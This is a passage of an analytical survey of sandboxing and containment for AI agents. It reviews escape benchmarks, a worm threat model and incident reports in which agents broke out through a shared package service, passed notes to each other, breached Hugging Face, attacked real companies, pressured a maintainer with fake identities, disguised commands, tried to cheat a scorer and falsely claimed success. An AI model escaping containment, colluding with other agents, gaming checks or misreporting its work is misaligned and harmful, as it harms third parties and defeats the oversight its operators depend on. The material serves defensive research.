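AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) extends this to large organisations. Someone signs in once and saves the browser's state as a profile, and later sessions start already signed in. AWS offers the feature to customers who run hundreds or thousands of automated sessions a day, and says it cuts set-up from minutes to tens of seconds. But a person who took over to authorise one task may have authorised all the sessions that reuse the profile, with nobody watching them.

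Santos-Grueiro calls this problem lingering authority, except that here the website controls the permission, so a gate around the agent may be unable to withdraw it. Deleting the virtual machine may not help either, because the site may accept a copy of the cookie stored elsewhere until it expires. Signing out on the site before the session ends is safer, as long as the site cancels the login session on its servers.

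If nobody deletes an AgentBay session, it stays open until it times out. The customer sets separate timeouts for inactivity by the agent and by the person. Until the session closes, it may still be signed in.

### AgentBay's evaluation

Piao and colleagues report large gains from takeover, but they describe the evaluation in their list of contributions as "with hypothetical data". The phrase may be left over from a draft, since the rest of the paper reads as if they had run every test. But they don't explain it, so their figures are at best weak evidence.

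The takeover test used an agent in Chrome with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent either worked alone or could ask a person to take over when it had difficulty. When floating advertisements covered part of the page, its success rate at reading the text was 27% alone and 97% with a person available. On CAPTCHAs, the rate rose from 64% to 95%. For password entry, the rate was 100% with a person available, and there is no figure for the agent alone because it didn't have the password. A person typically needed 5 to 8 seconds to close an advertisement and 15 to 20 seconds to solve a CAPTCHA.

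Piao and colleagues claim an improvement of "more than 48%" in the paper's summary. This is the relative gain on CAPTCHAs, a rise of 31 percentage points from 64%. They don't report how many attempts any of the percentages are based on, so readers can't judge how much of a difference could be due to chance.

The scenarios also favour takeover, because each contains an obstacle that a person can remove in seconds. The results mostly confirm that people can close advertisements, solve CAPTCHAs and enter passwords. They don't show how often such obstacles occur in ordinary work, or whether the agent would finish a long task afterwards. A person who solves a CAPTCHA and returns control to an agent also defeats the CAPTCHA's purpose, which is to exclude automated programs. OpenAI's position is that each website decides whether to admit its cloud browser.

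The two security tests compared AgentBay with an ordinary Linux machine where the agent had a user's normal permissions. In one, the agent tried to delete the whole file system and read secrets from the host. In the other, a malicious page tried to steal login tokens and send them to an outside server. Both attacks succeeded on the unprotected machine, while AgentBay confined the deletion to the session and blocked the outgoing connection.

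Almost any virtual machine would contain the deletion, so this test doesn't distinguish AgentBay from its competitors. Neither test tried to break the boundary. The theft test is also hard to reconcile with the design, because Piao and colleagues credit the default-deny policy with blocking the outgoing connection but elsewhere apply that policy only to inbound traffic and traffic between sessions. They may have added an egress rule for the test. If so, the result shows that a customer can configure AgentBay to block the connection, not that AgentBay blocks it by default.

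A third experiment ran a web agent called SeeAct on 14 easy tasks from a benchmark of 300. It completed five tasks (35.71%) on a physical machine and six (42.86%) in AgentBay. A difference of one task is too small to support Piao and colleagues' claim that this proves AgentBay is friendlier to agents, although there is no sign that AgentBay made the agent perform worse.

### Whether agents ask for help

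A person may take over because they notice a problem or because the agent asks for help. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, tests the two cases separately. In one mode, an expert watches the agent, takes control when it makes a serious error or is about to do something irreversible, and then hands control back. In the other, the agent can use an extra action to request specific help, and the expert does only what it asks.

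The intervention tests covered only two models and one program, the code editor VSCode. The table shows success rates at two levels of difficulty. Basic tasks involve a single function of the program, while full tasks require a series of operations.

| Model and task | Agent alone | Expert can take over | Agent can ask | Expert's time per task in takeover mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 16.0 seconds |
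| GPT-5, full | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 47.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 20.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, full | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 62.4 seconds |

Takeover raised the success rate by 44 to 61 percentage points, with larger gains for Qwen2.5-VL, the weaker model. On that model's full tasks, the average number of steps fell from 44.6 to 12.5 because the expert stopped the agent from wandering. Letting the agents ask for help achieved very little because they hardly did so. Neither model asked on any basic task, and on full tasks they asked about once in every three to five attempts. The percentages fit samples of 18 basic and 15 full tasks. If those were the sample sizes, asking gave each model one extra success.

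It is less clear that takeover saved the expert any work. Across all the software in *ProSoftArena*, people needed an average of 14.8 seconds to do a basic task and 83.1 seconds to do a full one. Experts who spent 16 or 20.8 seconds correcting an agent on a basic task in VSCode could perhaps have done it themselves in the same time, although VSCode tasks may be slower than average. The correction times also leave out the time experts spent watching the agent. Takeover makes more sense for long tasks that need only brief corrections, and this test included few of those.

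The agent in AgentBay's tests also had to request its takeovers, yet it reportedly succeeded at least 95% of the time. If those figures are real, the difference may come from the kind of obstacle. A login page or a CAPTCHA visibly stops an agent, whereas an agent that has chosen the wrong menu may not notice its mistake. Newer models may also be better at recognising when they are lost, and GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL both date from 2025. With agents like those two, a person who leaves a session running and waits for a request will probably get one at the login page, but may not get one when the agent deletes the wrong folder.

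## The case that a sandbox cannot be sufficient

An agent with no outside access can't push a fix, send a message or open the page where a person has just signed in. Builders therefore leave some channels open, and some security researchers conclude that no sandbox can be sufficient, however strong its boundary. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discusses this argument in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* and says he is mostly refereeing other people's claims.

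### From a package cache to a worm

Green's main example is OpenAI, whose agents got out of their training and evaluation sandboxes in spring 2026 through a proxy for software packages, the only exit OpenAI had allowed them, and later broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. A useful agent needs at least one permitted channel to the outside.
2. The service behind each channel has its own flaws and its own connections to other systems.
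3. Agents in separate sandboxes can influence one another through a service they share.
4. Personal agents that different people deploy share email and documents in the same way.

The need for access has grown quickly at Anthropic. In May 2026, the company wrote that about a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. It says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

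Each extra service also adds some chance of an exploitable flaw. If n services each have an independent chance q of such a flaw in a given year, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance for twenty services would be about 33%. Flaws in real services aren't independent, and a flaw matters only if an agent finds it, but a long list of approved addresses is riskier than a short one even if every entry is reputable.

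The less familiar part of the argument is that sandboxed agents can still influence each other. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but discovered that they could leave instructions for each other in their shared package cache. According to Green, these instructions changed what the recipients did, and the agents used the cache to divide up work.

The repair job has a similar channel in the shared repository. The hostile file might cause the agent to copy the file's instruction into the code it pushes. The push goes to the right branch, so the proxy lets it through. A colleague's agent then reads the instruction while reviewing the code and acts on it with the colleague's permissions, though neither agent has left its sandbox.

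Green, quoted in Willison (2026), calls these ingredients "the two halves of a worm" (a program that spreads by copying itself). One half is a message that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the message to the next agent. He suggests that email, Slack or shared documents could play the role of the package cache, and that people's personal agents could play the role of OpenAI's training runs.

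There is less evidence for this last step. OpenAI's alignment researchers have released evidence that models will pass on self-replicating injections, but Green notes that nobody has yet seen one in the wild. Deployed agents do seem to act on one another's posts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, where one agent reportedly posted about a bug in the site's code and others wrote and applied a fix. That was harmless, and these agents had joined the site to talk to other agents, whereas a worm would have to work on agents that were busy with something else.

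A threshold from epidemiology gives a rough idea of how easily a worm could spread between agents. If each hijacked agent's message reaches k other agents, and each of them obeys and forwards it with probability p, the outbreak grows only while k × p is greater than 1. At the 0.1% success rate that Anthropic reported for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, each message would have to reach more than 1,000 agents for the outbreak to grow. At 5%, roughly the rate after 100 adaptive attempts, it would have to reach more than 20. These rates come from a benchmark and may not apply to messages between agents. An average success rate could also mislead, because many personal agents run the same model, and a message that hijacks one copy will probably hijack many others.

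### Which conclusion follows

Sandboxes are still useful. Without one, the agent in the repair job could misuse not only the shared repository but also everything else on the developer's laptop.

Other safeguards also fail. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to allow or block the agent's actions. Willison describes an attack on it by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims that the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted egress and monitoring. Willison agrees that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

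The premises support a narrower conclusion, that a sandbox can't be sufficient for an agent that communicates, if we also assume that useful and harmful messages can travel over the same channel and the sandbox can't tell them apart. That assumption is true of email but less clearly true of a package cache, because installing a package only requires reading. A builder could give each agent its own read-only copy of the cache, which would stop agents from leaving each other messages there unless the software serving the copies had a flaw. The problem with OpenAI's shared cache was therefore at least partly in how it was built. The same remedy wouldn't work for a personal assistant, which has to send messages.

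A sandbox is more likely to be enough for an agent with no network connection, but even then the agent's work leaves the sandbox when somebody uses it. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives an example in which an agent puts malicious code into a software package in the project folder, and the user's editor later runs that code outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore relies on the sandbox to limit what commands can access, and on training and alignment to help the model use that access as the user intends.

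### Harm through delegated authority

Someone who lets an agent send email or spend money has authorised it to affect other people. If the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person or pays a fraudulent invoice, it does harm without escaping its sandbox.

Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, a consultancy's guide to an open-source personal agent, uses email as its standard example. Email gives an agent private information, text from strangers, and a way to send that information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Thoughtworks still recommends a separate machine and a strict list of permitted network addresses, but the list can't prevent a leak by email if it has to include the mail service. The guide describes sandboxing as a choice about what the user will let the agent access and what she is willing to lose.

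The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which endpoint (service address) it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI proposes tying every action to the person the agent acts for, the kind of action, the resource and the conditions. When authority passes from one agent to the next, it may only narrow, as with Progent's automatic policy updates.

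This rule would help with the gym agent, but it wouldn't stop an instruction from spreading through the repository. The colleague's agent receives no authority from the developer's agent. It reads a file and then misuses the authority the colleague gave it. A policy gate might block some of the resulting actions, such as a payment to an unknown recipient, but would probably miss a false statement in an email the agent is allowed to send.

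### Monitoring across agents

Docker's *17,600 Actions* proposes controls that cover several agents at once. One is to separate permission to read from permission to write. Another is to link records of identity and activity across runs, because thousands of actions can each look plausible while the agent's behaviour as a whole has departed from its task. With the package cache, a monitor inside one sandbox might record an agent storing a file, and a monitor inside another might record an agent fetching one. Only a system that monitored both sandboxes could detect that the agents were communicating.

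A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten compares a sandboxed agent to a prisoner who is an expert at picking locks. If the prisoner escapes, the jailer should post a guard instead of just buying a different brand of lock. The commenter adds that only a full air gap, meaning no network connection, gives certainty. But an air gap would make most agents useless for work that involves other people.

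Monitoring also requires someone to act on the findings. Green says that one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, that would confine the model itself rather than the commands an agent runs. The design is meant for models powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, by accident or malice.

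Mickens and colleagues worry that a rogue model might study its hypervisor, or the hardware beneath it, and later use what it learned to take control. They would therefore design their hypervisor, Guillotine, together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage devices that support it. This is meant to prevent side-channel leaks, which gVisor and ordinary virtual machines don't defend against, and to remove other ways for a model to examine and exploit the system. Guillotine would also have physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants and aircraft, so that its operators wouldn't have to rely on software alone.

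This would make the boundary much harder to break than an ordinary virtual machine's, but it wouldn't prevent harm through permitted channels. A model on perfectly isolated hardware still produces output, and if somebody sends that output as email, it can mislead a person or hijack another agent. The physical fail-safes could cut off such a model, but only if somebody noticed the problem in time.

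In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens recalls that as recently as 2025 some people told his group it was guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality". He partly agrees with critics who blame the recent escapes on weak sandboxes, since he thinks security researchers should work harder to strengthen them.

### Containment as part of a safety case

Another proposal is to make developers justify the whole set of protections before they proceed, in an argument called a safety case. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developers of the most advanced models, who would have to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

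*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, proposes requiring arguments that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. For the agents with the package cache, such a safety case might claim that the model was unlikely to attempt an escape, that an attempt would fail, and that staff would notice and stop one in time. To support the claim about containment, OpenAI would have had to list everything the sandboxes shared. A reviewer could then have asked which agents could write to the cache.

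Combining several protections gives less assurance if one cause can defeat them all. Suppose that alignment, containment and monitoring each fail one time in ten. All three fail together one time in a thousand if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always have the same cause. Some dependence is likely, because a model that is good at finding flaws in a sandbox may also be good at avoiding its monitors. A convincing safety case would need evidence about joint failures as well as about each protection separately.

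### The reply that poor construction is to blame

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of Coder, argues that many sandboxes are badly built and therefore easy to break out of, and that the OpenAI incident would have unfolded very differently in a properly configured one. Coder sells development environments, so it benefits if customers believe a better environment is the answer.

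People without that interest have made similar arguments. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in much the same way, and that the incident is surprising only to those who assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, had expected badly configured sandboxes among ordinary users but was surprised to see escapes at leading AI companies. He suspects that the escapes reflect how those companies approach security. Green's own account also provides some support, since OpenAI rebuilt the affected machine without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

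The TechRadar article would use georgebuilds' taxonomy to tell good sandboxes from bad ones. The taxonomy scores sandboxes from 0 to 4 in areas such as files, the network and credentials, and has mechanical rules for particular threats. For example, it counts data theft as addressed only if those three scores are all at least 2. It includes a program that tests a running sandbox, but nearly all the scores published so far rely on documentation.

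Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's environment from public statements, but most of the necessary information was missing. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism and said nothing about its limits on files and resources. Mickens understands why a company wouldn't publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but points out that problems are easier to find when more people can look for them.

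The scores the article does assign raise doubts about the standard. It gives the network boundary a 2, high enough to satisfy the network part of the rule on data theft, yet that boundary failed. It scores credentials at 0 or 1 because the agents used stolen ones to move through Hugging Face's systems. By Green's account, though, the agents got them by breaking into Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence of which secrets OpenAI had left in its sandbox. The taxonomy also grades each sandbox separately, but two sandboxes with excellent scores could still share a cache or a mailing list.

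The article itself acknowledges that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails and doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. It recommends automated kill switches, safety officers at each AI company, and outside audits. These measures go well beyond a better sandbox, so in practice the article's position is close to the view that a sandbox is not enough.

### Evidence that would favour each side

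Some of the existing evidence can support either side. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Schneier (2026) says "It won't work" and quotes the conclusion of a test of GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent skilled at hacking, because too much of the machine's software is open to attack. Those who blame sandbox failures on poor construction can answer that the test is weak evidence about a virtual machine built to contain such agents.

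People can always blame a failure on poor construction if they judge the sandbox only after it fails. To test that explanation, outsiders would have to grade sandboxes in advance and then record which ones failed. The explanation would be supported if escapes were concentrated among sandboxes with low grades. It would be supported more strongly if capable agents worked for a long time in highly graded sandboxes, with the email and repository access that real jobs require, and did no serious harm.

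The case that a sandbox cannot be sufficient is that agents could cause serious harm without escaping it. The clearest evidence would be such harm from agents whose boundaries and access policies had all worked as designed, for example if a self-replicating message spread between personal agents through ordinary email. The case would be weaker if builders could prevent this kind of influence between agents, perhaps by screening messages or making shared storage read-only, without making the agents much less useful.

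## Whether sandboxes hold against current agents

Researchers can test a sandbox by asking a model to break out of it, which shows whether the model can exploit a particular weakness. They can also study cases in which agents got out, or did harm through an opening in the sandbox, without being asked to. These cases show which weaknesses organisations leave in place, but only when somebody notices and publishes what happened.

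### Asking models to escape

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each of which places a model in a container with a deliberate weakness. Four of the weaknesses involve Kubernetes, eight the software that configures and starts containers, and six the host's kernel. Some are simple misconfigurations, such as a container with every privilege switched on, and others are published software flaws that the researchers reproduced by running old versions of the software.

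The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container can't reach the researchers' computers. A file on the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret text. The model gets a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and is told to escape and retrieve the text. Its prompt describes the work as authorised security research but doesn't identify the weakness. An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the exact text. This requirement matters because DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 86.7% of the failed attempts that the researchers checked.

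A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, based mainly on how long a professional would need, and two other experts' ratings were mostly within one point. Nine models made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Time for a professional | GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | Usually escaped |
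| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Escaped in 40% of attempts |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Never escaped |

Across all tasks, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49%, although the paper later gives 56% for Opus. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B at 16%.

These rates partly reflect how willing a model is to attempt an escape. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% of attempts. In 92.3% of its failures it gave up before using all its tokens, and it often asked for proof of authorisation. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training made it a weaker agent, but they can't confirm this. If GPT-5.2 was reluctant rather than less capable, its low score reflects a safeguard in the model and isn't evidence that the container is strong.

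Success also rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost around a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them. A single failed attempt is poor evidence that a container is secure, because the same model may succeed with a larger budget.

### Newer models and larger budgets

Marchand and colleagues soon added results for newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which escaped at least once in every task, compared with 56% of tasks for Opus 4.5. They describe the benchmark as saturated.

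That comparison exaggerates the improvement. The 100% is the share of tasks that Mythos Preview solved at least once in five attempts, whereas the 56% is a share of individual attempts. The newer models also had 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original budget. Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts, or about 84%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each escaped in about two thirds of theirs. This is still a large advance, but the figures don't show how much of it came from better models and how much from the larger budget.

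In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model crashed its own sandbox while trying to escape, so none of them shows a container withstanding a sustained attack. In practice, a crash would still help a defender, because it cuts off the agent and is likely to attract attention.

Every task uses a weakness that was already public, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether models can discover new weaknesses. During development, though, models found four escape routes that the researchers hadn't intended. Two relied on default login details for the virtual machine, and two on known kernel flaws other than the one under test. Even specialists designing an escape test overlooked these openings, so ordinary developers will probably overlook similar ones.

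The benchmark doesn't cover gVisor or attacks on a virtual machine monitor. It also has no monitoring, so models didn't have to avoid detection. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. Their results support this advice for containers with a known weakness, but don't include a success rate for fully patched, carefully configured containers.

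### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did find new flaws, but in a service they were allowed to use. Green's argument about shared package caches is based on this incident, which OpenAI described in a full technical report in August 2026.

OpenAI trained and tested models in a separate container for each run. The containers were supposed to isolate agents from OpenAI's other systems and let them reach the internet only through controlled services. Since agents needed to install software, OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network. For ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, OpenAI also switched off the classifiers its products use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do without them.

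In May, agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory. They didn't need a software flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given all of them the same login for installing packages. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and on 26 June others used a different flaw to gain administrator rights over the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing the next day. Agents reached the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

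On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines in which their sandboxes ran. The second agent then tried to reach the internet and failed, because OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. It got around this control by exploiting Artifactory, a service that the network policy permitted.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials. They also took over someone else's application on the cloud service Modal, and stored stolen material in a user's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI says the activity didn't affect its own customers' data or its products. Most of the activity came from an unreleased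 model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. They broke out of a container through the publicly known kernel flaw that OpenAI hadn't patched, and read 956 secrets from a store in its cloud. The container boundary mattered more here than in the attack on Hugging Face, because breaking out gave the agents control of a machine from which they could reach other systems.

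### Four warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access | The agents' activity continued |
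| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

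On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach. This was nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems and 55 days after they first used Artifactory to reach the internet. Hugging Face had already discovered the breach and announced it on 16 July.

The warning on 27 June is the hardest to explain because detection had worked, so better sensors alone would not have fixed the problem. The tool raised an alarm, and the staff who investigated found both the message board and its connection to the evaluation. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

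OpenAI has since changed both the sandbox and its response to alerts. High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls, and OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the research environment where the containers ran. Monitors examine models' reasoning and actions, and serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the default on 27 June would have been to pause the run, which continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

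OpenAI claims that its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgement about an incident it already understands, and the monitors may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before.

### What the outside investigators found

Three researchers from the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests never used the board.

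The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that they were trying to find solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the program that scored their answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. However, they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents may therefore have attacked another company to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

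The reports also seem to differ on whether agents' records are reliable, which matters for any defence that depends on reading them. METR found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records.

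METR's review was independent, but OpenAI set its limits. METR says the agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July and that nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, though METR says its report discloses every redaction important to the conclusions. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

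The review didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's investigation. METR also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of the four warnings rests almost entirely on OpenAI's word. OpenAI probably didn't invent the failures, since they are unflattering, but outsiders can't tell whether the account is complete.

### Anthropic's open connection

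OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, and the prompt told Claude that it had none. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking any boundary. Its task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve hidden text, and it usually assumed that the real systems it came across were part of the exercise.

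The most serious case involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It did this in four runs, and in each it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used to get further into its systems. In the remaining case, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

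The earliest of these runs dates from April, so detection took about three months. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records all along, but nobody had looked for it. When Anthropic did review them, it found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two organisations it initially reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment one. That seems right for the open connection, which simply trying to reach the internet before the first run would probably have revealed. This explanation is less convincing for the models' later behaviour. Opus 4.7 carried on against systems it knew were real. Mythos 5 recognised early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepts that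 Mythos 5 behaved less than ideally and plans more training to address this.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first transcripts. It has promised more continuous monitoring of tests and stricter checks on outside partners. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first post, that it was still analysing what had happened and planning an independent review with METR.

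### A sandbox that held

AISI had an incident of its own in July, but no agent escaped. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to get out. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

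Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single long effort by one agent, so the 19 aren't independent events.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to follow them. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The agents influenced one another through GitHub, as OpenAI's had through Artifactory, even though AISI's sandbox was working as designed.

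AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being careful. One member of the public was protected because they suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment separate from the agent's sandbox.

AISI detected its incident much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic detected theirs. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, which might have caught the agent sooner. It is now adding such monitoring and finer network controls, and will require a specific justification for internet access.

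### Four kinds of failure

The three organisations' sandboxes failed, or proved inadequate, in four different ways.

| Failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Broken boundary | OpenAI's agents took control of the machines around their sandboxes on 9 July, and broke out of an Artifactory container on 19 July |
| Wide access policy | Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection by mistake and AISI's had one by choice, while OpenAI's agents shared a login to a service where they could leave notes |
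| Compromised permitted service | OpenAI's agents exploited Artifactory to reach the internet and gained administrator control of it |
| Ignored alarm | OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' activity in May and June but let it continue |

The only failure common to all three cases is an access policy that was too broad. A stronger boundary would have made no difference in Anthropic's and AISI's tests, because the internet connection was already open. At OpenAI, agents broke a boundary, but they reached Hugging Face through Artifactory. This supports NVIDIA's decision to rank egress limits above a separate kernel.

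Boundaries still matter. Incidents with an open network are poor tests of them, because agents had no reason to attack a container when an easier route was available. Once a builder closes the easier routes, more depends on the boundary, and SandboxEscapeBench shows that recent models can usually get out of a container with a known weakness. The 19 July breakout, through an unpatched public flaw, was the kind of escape that the benchmark tests.

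Artifactory also shows why it can be hard to separate a policy failure from a compromised service. OpenAI had approved it as a package service, and agents found several ways to use it to get general internet access. After OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws it knew about, agents found another. Even giving each run its own read-only packages couldn't have guaranteed that Artifactory had no further flaws.

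Monitoring failed differently in each case. Anthropic had no alarm, AISI had a general one that took up to three days to go off, and OpenAI had several that didn't lead to a shutdown. Nobody was watching the agents closely while they worked, and the four classes leave out this shared problem.

### Why the agents looked for a way out

In all three cases, agents tended to search for openings when they couldn't complete a task in the intended way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model OpenAI tested had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Part of this difference is expected, because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the board as they used more reasoning tokens.

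Two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its simulated target. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made it seem to the agent that no legitimate solution existed. AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped when they had everything they needed.

Impossible tasks can have this effect even when they don't involve hacking. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents needed files from Google Drive for a spreadsheet task in a training run. It couldn't reach them from its sandbox, so it tried to compromise Artifactory to get internet access, but failed. A few days later, another agent couldn't reach a protein database it needed, and began the exchange of notes by asking whether any other agent had the file.

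These were training runs with an experimental set-up, so they don't show that a commercial coding agent would behave the same way when it can't download a package. But they weaken the assumption that only agents told to attack something will attack their sandbox. They also suggest an easy precaution, which is to check that an agent can complete its task with the access it has, and to give it a way to report that it can't. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route.

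### How far the incidents generalise

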